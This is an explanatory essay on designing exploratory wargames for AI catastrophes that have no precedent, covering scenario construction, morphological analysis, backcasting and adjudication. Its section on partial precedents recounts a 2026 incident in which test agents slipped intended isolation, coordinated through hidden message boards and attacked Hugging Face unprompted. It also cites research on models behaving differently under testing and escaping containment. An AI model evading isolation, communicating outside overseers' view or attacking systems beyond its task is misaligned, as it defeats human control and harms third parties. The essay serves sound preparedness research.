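# Designing Wargames to Explore AI Catastrophes Without Precedent

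## How does exploring with a wargame differ from testing its players?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and face the consequences. It need not involve fighting. The players may be officials, bankers or engineers responding to an epidemic or a failed power grid. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, trace games about nuclear catastrophe back to the 1960s. They are among the researchers who have since run games about catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause.

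Researchers have no past case to study of a national-scale loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or of a crisis in which several governments and companies each suspect that another's AI started it. The usual ways of studying conflict work poorly for such events. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that historical studies cover only conflicts that occurred, that critics fault formal models for assuming rational and perfectly informed actors, and that people answering a survey about a crisis may never feel that they are in one. A wargame at least puts people inside the situation and makes them choose. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) makes a similar case for using games to study rare events in general.

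An evaluation game judges decisions or plans against a standard set beforehand, for instance to find out how well the players decide. An exploratory game uses what the players know, and what they run into during play, to find out which factors and relationships matter in a poorly understood problem, such as which decisions depend on which facts or who can block whom. The two can open with the same events and still need different roles, rules and notes, and a conclusion that is sound in one can be worthless in the other.

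### The parts of a wargame

*How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, defines wargames as abstract models of security problems, with rules that determine the results of players' decisions. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, lists four features of wargames: human players, scenarios, rules and consequences. Letchford and colleagues use a slightly longer list that also includes the game's objectives, a database of background figures for the players, and the models adjudicators use to estimate outcomes.

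In an invented example, the system through which a country's banks settle payments with one another stops working early on a Monday. Someone or something has altered the records. The malicious code resembles tools that a foreign intelligence service has used before, though a criminal group could have copied them. An AI company also admits that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment the previous Friday. This invented situation, with its actors, starting facts and assumed technology, is the wargame's scenario.

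Each player takes a role, such as the governor of the central bank or the security chief of the AI company, and gets a briefing sheet with that role's aims, powers and private knowledge. Players then make moves, which are statements of what their roles do, for example that the ministry cuts the settlement system off from the internet. Most games collect moves in rounds. During the game, the organisers also hand out injects, which are new events or pieces of information, such as a neighbouring country reporting the same fault at 10:15 or a newspaper publishing the story at noon.

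Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what follows from the players' moves. It may use dice and a table, a computer model, or a few experts who confer and announce a result. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, describe a common arrangement called the white cell, a group of non-players who take in the players' orders and create the situation for the next round. One complete playing of the game by one group is called a run. A debrief usually follows, in which the players explain what they were trying to do and the organisers reveal what they had kept hidden. A wargame that is mostly discussion and lasts a few hours is called a tabletop exercise.

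### Four types of policy game, and the experiment

In her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, RAND game designer Elizabeth Bartels sorted policy games by the kind of knowledge they produce. System exploration games and alternative conditions games help analysts understand a problem. Innovation games help them find solutions, and evaluation games help them judge those solutions. The scheme doesn't cover training. The table lists experimental wargames separately, alongside Bartels's four types, because they belong to a different tradition with stricter demands.

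| Type of game | What the designers want to learn | What they treat as data |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | How the problem fits together, as people with different knowledge see it | Players' accounts of actors, dependencies and gaps, with their reasons |
| Alternative conditions | Whether decisions change when circumstances change | Differences in decisions between versions of the game |
| Innovation | What anyone could do that nobody has yet proposed | New options, and the arguments players raise for and against them |
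| Evaluation | How well a plan or a team does | Results against a standard that the designers fixed beforehand |
| Experimental wargame | Whether one factor causes a change in behaviour | Logged choices from many runs, compared between randomly formed groups |

An exploratory game about an AI catastrophe is normally a system exploration game, sometimes with a round of innovation at the end. Bartels had earlier warned sponsors, in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, that broad, open questions tend to yield areas for further analysis, while focused ones yield hypotheses. A sponsor who wants a numerical answer would need a different method.

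People often credit ordinary wargames with an authority that only experiments can have. For a wargame to count as an experiment, Goldblum and Reddie require at least two games, or sets of games, that differ only in one factor (the treatment) and in who is playing. The designers must assign players to versions at random, repeat the games, log what happens, and publish enough detail for another team to replicate the experiment. Letchford and colleagues also require neutrality, meaning that players must have a range of actions open to them, including some that would count against the hypothesis.

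SIGNAL, a game built at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, has three fictional countries. Its designers wanted to know whether nuclear weapons with special effects, such as low-yield weapons, make players more likely to use nuclear weapons at all. They varied the capabilities players started with and compared the results. Thousands of people have played SIGNAL in hundreds of games. Goldblum and Reddie report some evidence that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, and that players use them in place of high-yield ones.

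To achieve this rigour, Letchford and colleagues had to keep the game simple enough to isolate a cause, and they acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the conversations with professional policymakers that a seminar-style game offers. AI catastrophes pose a more basic problem, because an experimenter has to know which factor to vary. In a crisis that nobody has seen, it is unclear what the factors are, and exploration can identify them. The two methods are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021), which describes an experimental game from 2018 called the International Crisis Wargame, treats games as more or less experimental depending on how much iteration, control and generalisability they have.

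### The same cyberattack as two different games

Suppose the country in the payments scenario has an incident plan, and its government wants to know whether the crisis team can carry it out. It needs an evaluation game. The designers decide in advance that a criminal group got in through a software supplier, with the help of an AI model that anyone can download. They then write a score sheet from the plan. The team earns three points for disconnecting the settlement system within an hour, two for copying the activity logs before any repair begins, and two for warning central banks abroad on the same day. It loses four if it publicly accuses a foreign state before two independent lines of evidence agree.

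Each role is a post named in the plan, played by the person who holds it. Every team receives the same injects at the same minute, and the adjudicator takes consequences from a prepared table, so that scores are comparable. The note-taker records times and departures from the plan. Afterwards the government can conclude that a particular team disconnected the system forty minutes late. If four teams out of five forget the logs, it can also suspect that the plan is badly worded. It cannot conclude that waiting for two lines of evidence is wise, because the designers assumed this when they wrote the score sheet.

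Goldblum and Reddie raise this worry about teaching games when they ask whether there is a "right" way to play. A fire drill has one, because its checklist is based on long experience of real fires. Designers have no such experience of an AI catastrophe without precedent, so a score mostly measures how far the players agree with the designers' guesses.

For the exploratory version, the designers keep the opening but drop the scoring. They also leave the culprit undecided, because a fixed culprit would tempt the white cell to reward the teams that happen to suspect the right one. They add the AI company and the suspected foreign government to the ministry, the central bank and the police, and leave one role open for any actor the players discover they need. The most important rule is that before each move, every team writes down the choice it faces, the facts it wants first, and what it would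 do under each possible answer. The white cell then tells the team what it would take to learn each fact, such as an hour, three weeks or a favour from a rival government, or that nobody can find it out.

In an imagined run, the central bank might want to restore its records from backup by evening, because wages are due on Tuesday. The police player objects that restoring will overwrite the traces that could show who broke in. The ministry asks whether the attack came from abroad, but when its team fills in what it would do under each answer, it finds that it would spend the first day the same way whoever the attacker was. The plan does depend on whether the intruding program is still running somewhere, because it could then corrupt the restored records too. Nobody at the table can tell them whether it is, and the AI company can vouch only for its own machines. Then a private security firm,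 which a bank had quietly hired, publicly blames the foreign government, and that government withdraws its offer to share server logs.

The notes from this run list every request for information and the decision it was holding up, the options that teams considered and dropped, and who was waiting for whom. Goldblum and Reddie identify conversation at the table and the record of decisions as the data of exploratory games. They see such games as mainly useful for learning what information policymakers need before they can decide and which resources or capabilities matter. The designers cannot tell from these notes whether the ministry played well.

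### What a structural insight claims

A structural insight is a finding about how a crisis is put together. There are four kinds, and the imagined run contains an example of each.

A wargame may show that a path is possible. For example, a bank hires a firm, the firm makes an accusation, and the government loses evidence it needed as a result. One run is enough to make such a path worth considering, provided that each step is something the actor could and might do. A critic can refute the path by showing that a step would fail, for instance because treaty obligations would have forced the foreign government to hand over the logs anyway.

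A decision can also depend on a fact, meaning that the same people with the same aims would choose differently if the fact were different. The ministry's plan for the first day depended on whether the program was still running, but not on attribution, or establishing who or what caused the attack. The rule about writing down a response to every possible answer is meant to show which facts a decision depends on. Without it, players ask for whatever they are curious about, and the note-taker cannot tell which answers they need to make the decision.

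Some claims that a wargame suggests are fairly easy to check outside the game. One is that two options exclude each other, as restoring the records and preserving the traces did. Engineers can say whether a restore overwrites the traces. Another is that a capability is missing. Several players wanted proof that no copy of the program was still active, and nobody had the means to provide it. An analyst can ask whether any real agency or company does.

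None of these is a claim about probability. If seven runs out of ten end with a premature accusation, the designers have learned something about those players with that briefing, but they cannot yet infer that the chance of one in the real world is 70 per cent. To infer that, they would need to know how the game's players, pressures and starting facts compare with those of real crises, and there have been no real crises of this kind. Goldblum and Reddie say that a game played once shows "a" potential future, not "the" future or the most likely one. The Hoover Institution likewise holds that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is not a solution method and that a good game yields increased understanding.

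Computer modellers had made a similar distinction a little earlier. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes using a model to reason about a system under deep uncertainty from using it to combine existing knowledge and make predictions, and warns that people often confuse the two. The same confusion does harm with games, because it is easy to remember a vivid game that ended in disaster as evidence that disaster will happen.

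### Telling a discovery from a built-in result

Designers can also be fooled by built-in results, which look like findings but which the scenario, rules or briefing had already fixed. The Hoover Institution warns designers against "baking in certain outcomes", and Goldblum and Reddie describe the worst case, in which a white cell steers play towards whatever conclusion the sponsor needs to justify a programme. Honest designers build in results too. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) reviewed a sample of declassified games, from the British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. Scholars still dispute how far games yield knowledge at all, but designers can catch some built-in results by asking whether the scenario, rules or briefing already stated the finding, and whether it would still appear if they were changed.

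The conflict between restoring the records and preserving the traces is worth pursuing if the police player raised it from experience, because it then came from outside the game. If the central bank's briefing sheet said that a restore destroys evidence, the players only repeated what the designers had told them. The designers can then change the game so that players can copy the damaged disks before restoring. If copying takes two hours, the conflict disappears, but if it takes four days and wages are due tomorrow, it remains. This makes the finding narrower and more useful, because it shows that the options exclude each other only where copying takes longer than the country can go without payments.

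Built-in results are harder to notice when they come from a game's rules than when they come from its briefings. If each team may take only one action per round, no team can combine two actions in the same round, so an exclusion recorded in the notes may be an artefact of that rule. Likewise, players who choose from a printed menu will lack any capability the designers forgot to include.

In a 2017 piece for War on the Rocks, Bartels treated surprise as the gap between the behaviour people expected and the behaviour they saw, and so advised recording what both players and designers expected before play began. Without such a record, designers can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they learned something from the game when they had put it there themselves.

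Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, built a theoretical model of a crisis on the Korean peninsula before running a game about it in Seoul. The game confirmed many aspects of the model. It also turned up options and considerations that the model lacked, and Davis added them. These additions are stronger evidence than the agreement that the players contributed something, because nobody can have copied them from the model. Agreement between a model and a game counts for less when the same people made both.

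A result built into the scenario may be true, but the credit for it belongs to the research behind the scenario. Players may also share a mistaken belief that no briefing gave them, so a finding can pass both of the test's questions and still be wrong. This is a real risk with AI, because the people who come to such games have often read the same forecasts.

### Who runs AI crisis games

Games about AI crises come from universities, research institutes and, it now appears, AI companies. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had run a tabletop exercise on an AI arms race by 2019, which Letchford and colleagues cite as a typical seminar-style game, built for exploration. RAND has used its Day After games for AI crises. Intelligence Rising, run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is among the longest-running series. Its players act as states, such as the United States and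 China, and as companies racing to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role play and got its first structured rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford the following year. The facilitators have published lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

Intelligence Rising has two stated purposes, to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. These can conflict, since a designer who wants to raise awareness has a reason to make catastrophe easy to reach. The lessons come from a structured elicitation of three senior facilitators, so they are limited to what those facilitators noticed and remembered. One finding is that a race between technology firms generally emerges. This looks largely built in, because the game sets up conditions resembling a race. Another is that firms stress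 safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. That behavior does not follow from the premise of a race alone, so it is more likely than the race to have come from the players themselves.

The companies' own exercises are much less open to inspection. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not describe any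 roles, rules or adjudication, so these may be tabletop exercises or something looser.

Their aim seems closer to innovation than to system exploration. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the executives hope to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a first catastrophe. The planners assume that Democrats will emerge from the midterm elections stronger and move fast against AI, then face an ageing Congress ill-equipped to respond, an economy that depends on AI investment, and freely downloadable models already in circulation. If an exercise built on these premises ended with Congress floundering, the result would repeat what the planners had assumed. Rerunning it with a better-prepared Congress would show how much of the result depended on those premises. Many industry insiders also told Curi that they expect a major event within six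 to twelve months. That is a claim about probability, which would need evidence from outside the exercises.

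## How is a scenario built when there is no past case to copy?

Nobody has records of a national catastrophe caused by AI, so designers start from a question they want the players to help answer and from a mechanism, which is a chain of causes that could lead from a first fault to serious harm. The designer of a flood exercise, by contrast, can take the last flood, move it to another town and raise the water by a metre. Records show when the first street flooded, which pumps failed and the order in which people called for help.

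### The question and the mechanism

Designers start with the question they want the game to answer because it determines what the briefing may reveal. The briefing cannot name the culprit if they want to learn how a government works out who is responsible for an attack. But it probably should if they want to learn how the government would contain a runaway program, because players may otherwise spend the whole session on attribution.

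*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND chose the questions for a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The team wanted to learn what officials would try to find out in an AI crisis, which capabilities they would lack, and which response plans somebody should have written in advance. The team based one scenario, the Robot Insurgency, on loss of control of AI because the possible harm is so large, even though nobody knows how it would happen.

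For the mechanism, designers can borrow from engineers who assess the safety of dangerous industrial plants. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the parts of a complete risk scenario: the initiating hazard, the conditions already in place, the intermediate events in causal order (including what people do), the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. In the payments example, the hazard might be an AI agent leaving its test environment, and one condition might be that a supplier to the banks rents computers from the same provider as the AI company. An intermediate event is an engineer dismissing an alert. The banks' nightly comparison of records is a barrier, and the harm is that wages go unpaid. Barriers deserve the most care in a game because they are where players can act, and players could not change the outcome if no barrier could ever hold.

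Conditions are easier to write well when someone can check them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on where an AI system is used, what resources it can access and what actions it is permitted to take, because researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies inside a system lead to loss of control. For example, a bank can confirm whether an agent may send payment instructions without a second signature, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the agent is "deceptive".

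### Breaking an assumption

A designer can also take the question from an existing plan. In assumption-based planning, analysts list what has to be true for a plan to work, including what its writers thought too obvious to write down. They then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the planners would have to change the plan if the assumption failed, and vulnerable, meaning it could fail during the plan's lifetime. The designer picks one of these assumptions and writes a scenario in which it fails.

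The incident plan in the payments example assumes that the company whose AI is at fault will notice and report the problem, that officials will recognise when an odd fault becomes an emergency, and that engineers can isolate the program once they find it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt all three assumptions. Detection relies on tests before release, in which a model may act differently, and on monitoring by the developers themselves. Companies' safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

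To test whether a plan depends on an assumption, the designers cross out the assumption and reread the plan. If the same people would still do the same things in the same order, breaking the assumption would make a dull game. Crossing out "the company will notice first" changes a great deal. The scenario then opens with a foreign bank reporting the fault while the AI company denies, in good faith, that its agent is involved. The designers want to see what people do when their first instruction was to wait for the company's call.

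Designers should break only one assumption per run. If the company fails to notice and the backups are also corrupt, nobody can tell afterwards which failure made the players abandon the plan. A more basic limit is that the method needs an existing plan. For many AI catastrophes there isn't one, so designers need another way to cover the possibilities.

### Morphological analysis: combining the dimensions

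Morphological analysis is a way of listing the forms a problem could take. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces it to Fritz Zwicky, who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Analysts choose a few dimensions of the problem, list the possible values of each, combine the values in every possible way, and strike out the combinations that contradict themselves.

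*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes how the method was used in Norwegian defence planning. A small group of experts described any outside threat to Norway by its actor, goal, method and means. Their lists of options for each gave 768 combinations, of which 12 passed the check. The group sorted these 12 into six classes, ranging from a strategic attack to ordinary crime.

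An AI incident might have the five dimensions below. A scenario takes one entry from each column, and entries in the same row have no special connection.

| Origin | Cause, when the first decision is due | System affected | Time from first sign to serious harm | Who can stop it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group running an AI model on its own machines | Established | Bank payments | Minutes | The company that runs the AI |
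| A foreign state running its own AI system | Disputed | Electricity grid | Days | Several governments and companies together |
| A company's AI agent acting on nobody's orders | Unknown | Data centres | Months | Nobody |
| A company's AI system failing at its proper task | | | | |

Multiplying the column lengths gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. Reading them all would take weeks, but the analysts can check pairs of values instead, because if two values cannot occur together, every combination containing both is impossible. Pairing the four origins with the twelve values in the other columns gives 48 pairs. Those other four columns can be matched with one another in six ways, with nine pairs each, which adds 54 pairs for a total of 102. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, notes that each new dimension multiplies the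 number of combinations while the number of pairs grows far more slowly, so a few hundred judgements are enough for a field of 100,000 combinations.

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair. One is a logical contradiction, where the words exclude each other. If a criminal group or a foreign state runs the AI, the company that runs it cannot be the one to stop it, which rules out two pairs. Another is an empirical incompatibility, where the pair conflicts with what people know about the world. Investigators do not establish a cause within minutes, and several governments and companies do not agree on a joint response that quickly, which rules out two more. Striking out these four pairs removes 108 combinations and leaves 216.

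Ritchey's third reason is normative, meaning that the analysts think something ought not to happen. For example, a ministry might want to strike out an attack by a friendly state because the subject is embarrassing. In a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), Ritchey warns that analysts must use such constraints carefully and label them clearly. They are of little use in an exploratory game, because officials may have no plan for an event they prefer not to discuss.

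The check also exposes careless wording. If the designers had called the third origin "an AI system beyond human control", it would by definition have contradicted two of the three entries in the last column, and the check would have ruled out every case in which people regain control. The columns also have gaps. A government might be able to stop an incident alone, for example by ordering a data centre to disconnect. Adding that value would bring the total to 432 combinations and 115 pairs, but it is worth the extra work because players are likely to raise the possibility.

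Ruling out too many pairs of values does more damage than ruling out too few. Suppose a designer reasons that only a joint response could stop a foreign state's attack, that joint responses take longer than minutes, and that "foreign state" and "minutes" are therefore incompatible. The field already excludes a joint response within minutes. Ruling out this pair would also remove six possible combinations in which the state's attack does its harm within minutes and nobody can stop it. To avoid this mistake, Ritchey asks of every pair whether the two values constrain each other directly or only through something else.

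Judgements that rule out a pair on empirical grounds can also go out of date. Johansen's group removed the pairing of a state with military control over all of Norway because it judged that Russia, the only candidate, lacked the capacity then and for the foreseeable future. This also removed every scenario in which the goal was to overthrow the government, a quarter of the original field, because that goal presupposed such control. Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when analysts judge a pair differently. In the AI example, a joint response within minutes becomes possible if governments and companies set up an automatic disconnection in advance, and allowing that pair restores 24 combinations.

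Ritchey reports that the check can typically cut a field by 90 or even 99 per cent, and Johansen's cut exceeded 98. In the AI example, it cuts the field by only a third. That is reasonable because people have little experience with which to rule out combinations on empirical grounds. A designer who ruled out 98 per cent of the possible AI catastrophes would have to explain how they knew enough to do so.

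### Choosing a few scenarios

No calculation picks the final scenarios. One approach is to choose combinations that confront players with different problems. From the 216, a designer might take these:

- The cause is disputed, bank payments fail over several days, and only several governments and companies together can stop it. All four origins fit, so the designers can leave the culprit open, and one opening covers four combinations.
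- A company's AI agent spreads through data centres over months. Everyone knows the cause and nobody can stop it. Attribution, which dominates the payments game, is settled before play starts, and the players must decide what to live without.
- A company's AI system fails at its proper task and the electricity grid goes down within minutes. The company could stop it, but the cause is unknown, so the people with the switch do not realise that they are the ones who should use it.

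The pair check compares only two values at a time, so someone still has to read each chosen combination as a whole and judge whether it makes sense.

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) give an example from a one-day workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. They picked five of the 30 possible combinations of five paths for AI progress, two levels of controllability and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two or one). They favoured extreme cases because these are more challenging and planners tend to neglect them. They think people are highly unlikely to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, but they kept scenarios in which this happens because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Readers can see these reasons and disagree with them, which is seldom possible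 when a designer simply has an idea for a story.

### Backcasting: working back from the outcome

A combination of values does not show how the crisis came about, which players need to know. In backcasting, the designers assume that the outcome has happened and ask what must have been true just before it, and then before that. Johansen describes a proposal by Wright and Goodwin to use this "backward logic" for rare and extreme events, which people tend to miss when they reason forward from present trends.

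Suppose that three weeks after the first fault, the country's banks still cannot settle payments. They must have tried to restore their records, and the restored records must have become corrupted again, so the program is still running somewhere outside the banks' control. Nobody has switched it off, perhaps because copies sit on rented machines in several countries and each owner takes them for a customer's ordinary software. For the copies to spread so far, someone must have ignored the first signs. Five weeks earlier, an engineer saw unusual traffic and dismissed the alert because stopping the test would have delayed a product.

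Each step back gives the designers a condition to write into the scenario and a possible barrier, such as a register of who is running what on rented machines, or a rule about who may dismiss an alert. The weakness of this procedure is that it assumes the catastrophe happens, so it nearly always finds a path to it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore allows assessors to combine backward analysis from the harm with forward projection from the AI system's features. For a game, a second person can go through the finished chain from the beginning and ask at each step what else might have happened. If nearly every branch ends in a quick recovery, the scenario may still be worth playing, but the designers now know that it depends on one engineer and one alert.

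Players can also backcast. At the end of some of RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues asked participants what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce its effects.

### Partial precedents

Even if a catastrophe is new as a whole, some of its components may already have occurred. A partial precedent is a real event that contains one or more of them. Designers can take numbers from it that they would otherwise have to invent, and they can cite it if a player objects that nothing like the scenario could happen.

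The most useful incident so far dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents were taking a routine test of hacking ability, with certain safeguards switched off, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test, though nobody had told them to attack it.

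OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent opened the main message board on the evening of 8 July with a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. An agent that arrived about ten hours after the board opened became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. But the agents did not always cooperate well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*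 (2026) quotes a complaint on the board that other agents were blocking a queue and ignoring requests to pause.

These figures are approximate. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. It had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also reports that its data missed a small fraction of the activity.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July. It connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the intrusion began, and said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's own presentation that the company learned of its role when it asked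 Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

An OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later, but the people leading the response did not realize that the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

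The incident matches one of the 216 combinations in the worked example: a company's agents acting on nobody's orders, an unknown cause, data centres, a matter of days, and a company that could stop them once it knew. Designers can therefore easily see how much of a new scenario the precedent supports. The payments game has the same speed and includes the same origin as one possibility. It changes the system affected and who can stop the incident, so the designers need other evidence for those parts. Players might have called the dismissed alert in the backcast contrived, but it now has a real counterpart.

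Attribution may not take nine days in another crisis. OpenAI could search its own agents' transcripts, and no rival government was hiding files from it, so attribution could take far longer in an international crisis. It could also be quicker, since AI companies now know what to look for. A designer can use nine days as the middle case and also run the game with two days and with thirty to see which decisions change.

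It helps to record whether people have observed each component in ordinary use, only in tests, or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) separates indicators, which are behaviours that in theory would signal loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of them. It also gives more weight to incidents in products than to findings from research settings. The Hugging Face case is hard to classify because the agents were in a test but the victim was real. Even if every component had a precedent, the scenario would still add the claim that they can happen together. Separate cases of agents cooperating, alerts going unheeded and payment systems failing do not establish this.

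### The date, the rest of the world and the experts

Smith and colleagues set their exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and told participants to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities would stay much the same unless the scenario specified a change. A near date lets players use what they know. An official playing the treasury, for example, knows which laws apply and whom to call. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set their scenarios in 2030, but say they could also have chosen 2027 or 2035, and that moving the date would only change how likely each level of AI ability is. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that companies write scenarios for several horizons, from the next few months to several years.

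Setting a scenario at a later date forces the designers to invent more, and any detail they invent may build a result into the game. Players in a game set in 2035 need to know who governs, what banks run on and whether anyone still writes software by hand, and they will reason from whatever the designers tell them. A nearer date requires less invention, but the scenario soon goes out of date. Designers who reuse one should reset the date and check the assumed technology again.

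A scenario that gives the attacking AI new abilities but leaves every network as vulnerable as it is today favors the attackers, because they have had a year of progress and the defenders have had none. If players then find that they cannot respond, that result is partly due to the designers' choice. One remedy is to give the defenders the same generation of AI in some runs and see whether players still cannot respond.

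Technical experts can best check a scenario when it is laid out as separate steps, before anyone turns it into a story. For each step, the designers ask the experts what would have to be true for it to happen, what would stop it, and whether it is possible now or only by the scenario's date. The experts should answer in writing before they hear one another's views, and the reviewers should include people who did not write the scenario. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* warns that scenario analysis depends largely on the participants' knowledge, because the method offers no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces.

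An expert who rejects a step should have to name the barrier that would prevent it. Before July 2026, a reviewer could have dismissed the idea of a thousand agents organising themselves by saying that developers keep test agents apart. The designers could then have asked how anyone knew that this barrier would hold. If the reviewer had said only that the idea sounded like science fiction, the designers would have had nothing to examine. In RAND's exercises, a specialist also briefs the players and answers their questions on the day, so any gap in the mechanism is likely to emerge in front of the players, who are best able to exploit it.

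### Vivid detail and the single story

Good scenarios are vivid, and people tend to judge a vivid event as more likely than one described without detail. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen. If a story contains five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate the more detailed story as more probable. A player who has spent two hours with the engineer, the dismissed alert and the unpaid wages may leave believing that a real catastrophe will happen this way.

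Removing all the detail would ruin the game. The police player could not have objected to restoring the records if the scenario hadn't said how the banks would do it. Designers can keep the details that affect a decision, cut the rest, and list on a separate sheet which facts come from real incidents and which they made up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask their readers to treat each scenario as a "What if they occurred?" question. A facilitator can ask players to do the same, and can explain that the scenario is one of 216 combinations and why the designers picked it. In the debrief, the facilitator can change incidental details, such as the city or company where the fault occurs, and ask whether anyone would now decide differently.

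After months of work on one mechanism, the designers may also begin to see it as the problem itself, and their sponsor may buy equipment for it. Johansen calls misplaced causality a major source of bias in scenario building. He also argues that defence planners need a varied set of scenarios, because a single threat cannot adequately represent the dangers a country faces. Even a varied set can omit relevant cases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside the combinations in which AI short of AGI escapes control, because control seemed more feasible for less capable systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably belong in that excluded group.

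Contrasting scenarios are the main remedy, but they use up sessions. A team that can assemble players twelve times can run one scenario twelve times or three scenarios four times each, and the second is usually better for exploration. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes also show how much a finding depends on the story, if the designers change one value at a time and record which. One of the twelve sessions is worth keeping for a scenario written by someone who thinks the main mechanism is wrong.

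## How can rules decide outcomes that nobody has observed?

When players try something in a wargame, somebody has to decide whether it works. Records can help with some moves. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025), Tom Mouat, who commands a British military school for wargaming, takes the odds of a sniper's shot from the marksman's past scores and a missile's reliability from trials. He puts politics, influence and cyber operations in a separate class, which he labels "unmeasurable" because human nature or a lack of data matters more there. Nearly every move in a game about an AI catastrophe belongs in that class.

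The white cell still has to rule on outcomes that nobody has observed. If the ministry in the payments example disconnects the settlement system, whoever decides whether the intruding program stops spreading is making an assumption about the world. The forms of adjudication differ in who makes that assumption, when they make it, and whether the players can see it and object.

### Where rulings get their knowledge

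*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two broad kinds of game, quantitative and qualitative. In a quantitative game, players choose from a set list of actions and the rules determine the consequences. In a qualitative game, players describe what they would do, which can be anything possible in real life, and a moderator decides the outcome where the game needs one.

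Under fixed rules, the designers set the odds before anyone plays. For example, a disconnection might stop the program on a roll of 3 or more with one die, a two-in-three chance. Designers of an artillery game could take that figure from firing trials, but here the designers have made it up. A made-up table is still useful because every team faces the same odds, anyone can read them, and the designers can change one number and play again. However, the made-up number looks like a measured one. Kristan Wheaton of the US Army War College, writing in the college's online journal War Room (2020), points out that players learn the model underneath a game, which is always a simplification and may be the wrong one. An official could leave the payments game believing that disconnection works two times in three.

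The Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel* began with tables of this sort in the early nineteenth century. Later umpires dropped many of them and ruled from their own experience of war, which was faster and let them handle moves that no table covered. Such rulings are only as reliable as the umpire's experience. An engineer who has restored a bank's records can rule on how long a restore takes, but nobody has comparable experience of a program that resists removal, so even a distinguished AI researcher would be ruling on that from theory. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes "Senior Officer Present", which in an AI game would mean deferring to the most famous researcher in the room.

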